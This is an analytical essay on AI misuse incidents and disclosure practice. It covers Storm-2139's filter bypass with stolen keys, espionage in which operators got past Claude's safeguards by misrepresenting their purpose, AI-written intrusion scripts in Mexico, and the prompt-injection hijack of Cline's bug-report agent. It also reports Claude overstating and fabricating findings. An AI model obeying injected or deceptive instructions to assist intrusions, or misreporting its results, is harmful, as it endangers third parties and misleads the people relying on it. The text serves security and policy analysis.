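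Of the practices for reporting software flaws, deadlines are the hardest to apply to jailbreaks. A researcher can credibly threaten to publish a software flaw after 90 days, since customers could then take precautions. A responsible researcher can't make the same threat with a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons, because publishing it would endanger strangers who had no part in the delay. A clearinghouse could instead announce after, say, 30 days that a named company still hadn't blocked a serious jailbreak, while keeping the method secret. Some attackers might then target that company's model, so in the worst cases the clearinghouse might tell only the government at first.

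Open-weight models don't fit this timetable, because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded. CSET compared AI systems that vendors can't or won't patch with old versions of Windows that no longer receive updates. Windows users can upgrade, but an attacker with an old copy of a model has no reason to. A private report can still help the developer train the next model or decide whether to release its weights.

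## When does one attack harm both the deployer and the public?

In the examples of the chatbot that explains how to make a poison gas and the email assistant that leaks files, each attack has one kind of victim, but some real attacks are harder to sort. Attackers have stolen from a deployer's customers to misuse a model, used a model to break into other organizations, and probably hijacked a company's AI agent to reach the people who use its software.

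### Stolen access in the Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' accounts to make forbidden images. The accounts gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. A customer's software can access the service with an API key, which works like a password. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that a group it calls Storm-2139 collected keys that customers had left in public places online. The group then sold access, along with instructions for making harmful content.

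According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the group's software let people with little technical skill send requests using a stolen key and see which ones the filters rejected. Its users got past the filters and produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

The customers lost money, because the requests drew on their accounts. Microsoft lost computing power and spent months investigating. The people in the images, who had no connection to the service, suffered the kind of harm that the misuse framing addresses, though on a far smaller scale than the disasters described in frontier safety policies.

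The users broke Microsoft's terms, which forbid sexually explicit content and attempts to work around a product's technical limits. But when Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, it relied on laws that mostly protect property and business. The court let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

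The complaint makes seven claims: computer fraud, two kinds of interference with the protections on copyrighted software, misuse of the Microsoft trademark, racketeering, trespass on Microsoft's computers, and interference with its customer contracts. Each describes an injury to Microsoft or its customers, and Microsoft seeks nothing for the people in the images. A company can generally sue only over its own losses, so the harm to the public entered the case indirectly. In the trademark claim, for example, Microsoft objects that the images carried hidden data naming it as their source, which could damage its reputation.

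The copyright claims come closest to treating a jailbreak as illegal in itself. Microsoft argues that its content filters are creative works and that the group bypassed them to gain access to protected software. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, and damages for that number would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million. A court might not accept that a content filter protects software in the sense the law requires.

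Without the theft, Microsoft would have had a much weaker case. If the users had jailbroken the image generator from their own accounts, they would have had permission to use the computers, and no customer would have lost money. Microsoft could have closed their accounts and perhaps sued for breach of contract, but the claims of fraud, trespass and interference depend largely on the stolen keys. The complaint also lists three users who had stolen access but apparently made nothing that broke the content rules, so a team looking only for harmful images would have had no reason to pursue them.

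Stolen keys also weaken a developer's defences against misuse. Monitoring links suspicious requests to an account, but here the account belonged to an innocent business. Closing it would have punished that business, while the thief could have switched to another key.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case with worse consequences, in which criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, stole AI keys belonging to one of their victims. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and broke into a French retail chain.

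### Breaking into organizations with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

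The operators got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

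If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's findings. Claude often overstated them and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that did not work.

Outsiders could verify little of this. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which defenders normally search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without any indicators, other organizations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them.

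Beaumont also objected that the techniques were ordinary and that existing tools could already carry them out. Anthropic's own account is consistent with this, since it describes a mainly open-source toolkit. The objection weakens any claim that Claude gave the group new abilities, but a group can benefit a great deal from doing familiar things with less labour.

#### The intrusions in Mexico

A case from Mexico is better documented because an outside security company, Gambit, recovered the attacker's own files. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organizations and steal large amounts of official data and civilian records. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that the attacker exploited at least 20 flaws, and that Anthropic investigated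 and banned the accounts involved.

Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. One of Claude's scripts was 17,000 lines long.

While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial control systems and identified it as an important target. The attacker had not previously set out to find such systems. Claude then tried many passwords on the server, but none worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker ever reached those systems.

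Dragos found well-known techniques here too. The AI mainly added speed, producing in hours tools that would once have taken days or weeks. Gambit and Dragos both sell security services, and Gambit had just announced $61 million in funding, so both stood to gain from a dramatic story. Dragos's conclusion was still fairly cautious. It had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it judged that the models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

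Attackers have since become more ambitious. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack's tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

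Independent confirmation of AI-assisted attacks is still uncommon. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks published reports, lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did so. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of them. The total doesn't show how many attackers needed a jailbreak, since some requests look harmless and an open-weight model may have no working safeguards.

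### The hijacking of Cline's bug-report agent

An attacker who can hijack someone else's agent doesn't need an account with an AI company. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a chain of flaws that the security researcher Adnan Khan published on 9 February 2026. An outsider could hijack the agent with a prompt injection in a report, then exploit other weaknesses to release software in Cline's name.

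Eight days later, someone released an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, everyone who updated the program also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a legitimate open-source project and states that the release contained no malicious code. Cline published a corrected version the same day.

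In his post-mortem, Saoud Rizwan traced the incident to the prompt injection flaw and badly configured permissions. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says only that the injection "may have enabled" the theft of the credentials behind the release. Prompt injection is therefore the probable cause, but the public evidence leaves some doubt.

The agent belonged to Cline, but the unwanted software ended up on the computers of Cline's users. The application-security framing covers them as users, although they had never used the bug-report agent and had no say in what it was allowed to do. If the attacker had added malicious code, it could have spread into the products these developers were building and harmed people who had never heard of Cline.

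In a more serious hypothetical case, a security company has verified access to a model with few restrictions on hacking and runs an agent on it. A stranger plants an instruction in code that the agent will examine, and the agent follows it and attacks another organization. The stranger has used the restricted abilities without passing the verification checks or jailbreaking the public version of the model. For the attacked organization, the injection has the same effect as a jailbreak.

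Parts of this scenario are already familiar. In the US government's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Anthropic lists prompt injection of other people's AI deployments among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

### What two separate teams would notice

The table shows how two teams might see these attacks if one worked only from a frontier safety policy and the other only from OWASP's list for LLM applications.

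| Attack | What the frontier policy team would notice | What it would miss | What the OWASP team would notice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139's use of stolen keys | A way around account bans and identity checks | The customers' losses, and images that are harmful but not catastrophic | Filter bypasses, and outsiders running up computing costs | The people in the images |
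| Espionage with Claude Code | A model that can do most of the work of an intrusion | Intrusions too small to count as a catastrophe | Very little, since the agent followed its own user | The organizations that the user attacked |
| The unauthorized Cline release | Little, unless the agent had dangerous abilities | An ordinary agent's access to many other people's computers | Prompt injection and excessive permissions | Possible harm to people who don't use Cline |

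A team following a frontier policy, OWASP's list, or both would have had little reason to act for the people in Storm-2139's images. The harm is too small for the policy and falls outside the applications the list is meant to protect. Microsoft had grounds to act because its content rules forbid such images regardless of the scale of the harm.

The espionage victims would not have found the attack on OWASP's list either, because an organization can be attacked with AI without using AI itself. Dragos recommends much the same defences against these intrusions as against human ones, such as strong authentication and close network monitoring.

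A frontier policy team would care about what the model could do, but might focus on the wrong model. All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos models, which had stronger safeguards against it. This is encouraging evidence for those safeguards, although Anthropic couldn't count the attackers it failed to detect. The report also shows that criminals can do considerable damage with models that lack a developer's strictest safeguards.

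### Should companies join safety and security work?

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that people who manage AI risks should consider both. Microsoft's response to Storm-2139 gives this view some practical support. The company reported in May 2025 that its AI incident response team had escalated the problem to the whole company. Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys, improved the filters that users had bypassed, helped customers secure their accounts, and shared information with known victims.

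If Microsoft had replaced the keys without improving the filters, anyone who stole another key could have generated the same images. Improving only the filters would still have let thieves spend customers' money on permitted content.

The evidence of an attack can also be divided between teams. Someone responsible for a company's accounts may see an unexplained bill, which looks like a billing error. Someone monitoring for misuse may see a respectable customer suddenly trying to break into a retailer, which looks like the customer has turned criminal. Together, these facts suggest a stolen key.

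Still, there are good reasons to keep much of the work separate. A biologist who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon may know nothing about securing an email assistant. Jailbreaks and prompt injections also need different fixes, often from different companies. And the more people a team has, the harder it is to keep a weapons jailbreak secret.

A joint team would have particular trouble deciding what to fix first. CVSS gives weapons instructions a score of zero, while a scale based on uplift doesn't help much in ranking leaks of customers' files. If the team ranked problems by the number of complaints, leaks would probably come first. A merged process could easily neglect the rarest and most dangerous jailbreaks.

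A small deployer, such as a shop that adds a chatbot to its website, can protect its customers' data and limit what the chatbot can do, but it has no way to assess biological weapons risk. Requiring it to try would cost money without making anyone safer.

These objections to sharing tests, experts and severity scales are weaker against a shared procedure for receiving reports and responding to incidents. Whoever receives a report could ask whether the problem endangers the deployer's data or users, and separately whether it could help someone harm outsiders. A report of a stolen key being used for cyberattacks would then go to both teams, while a report of leaked calendar data would go only to security. This would require little of a large developer, and each team could keep its own priorities.

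The evidence for such an arrangement is limited because it comes from Microsoft's account of its own work, which the company had an interest in presenting well. A comparison of how quickly joint and separate teams at similar companies contain these attacks would be more informative.

A shared procedure inside one company also doesn't help if the developer and the deployer are different companies that don't exchange information. Their contracts could require the deployer to report stolen keys and hijacked agents promptly, and the developer to warn a customer whose account is sending harmful requests. According to Microsoft's complaint, the company already emails customers once it has confirmed abuse on their accounts. That could alert an innocent customer to a stolen key, but only if the thief's requests look abusive enough for Microsoft to investigate.
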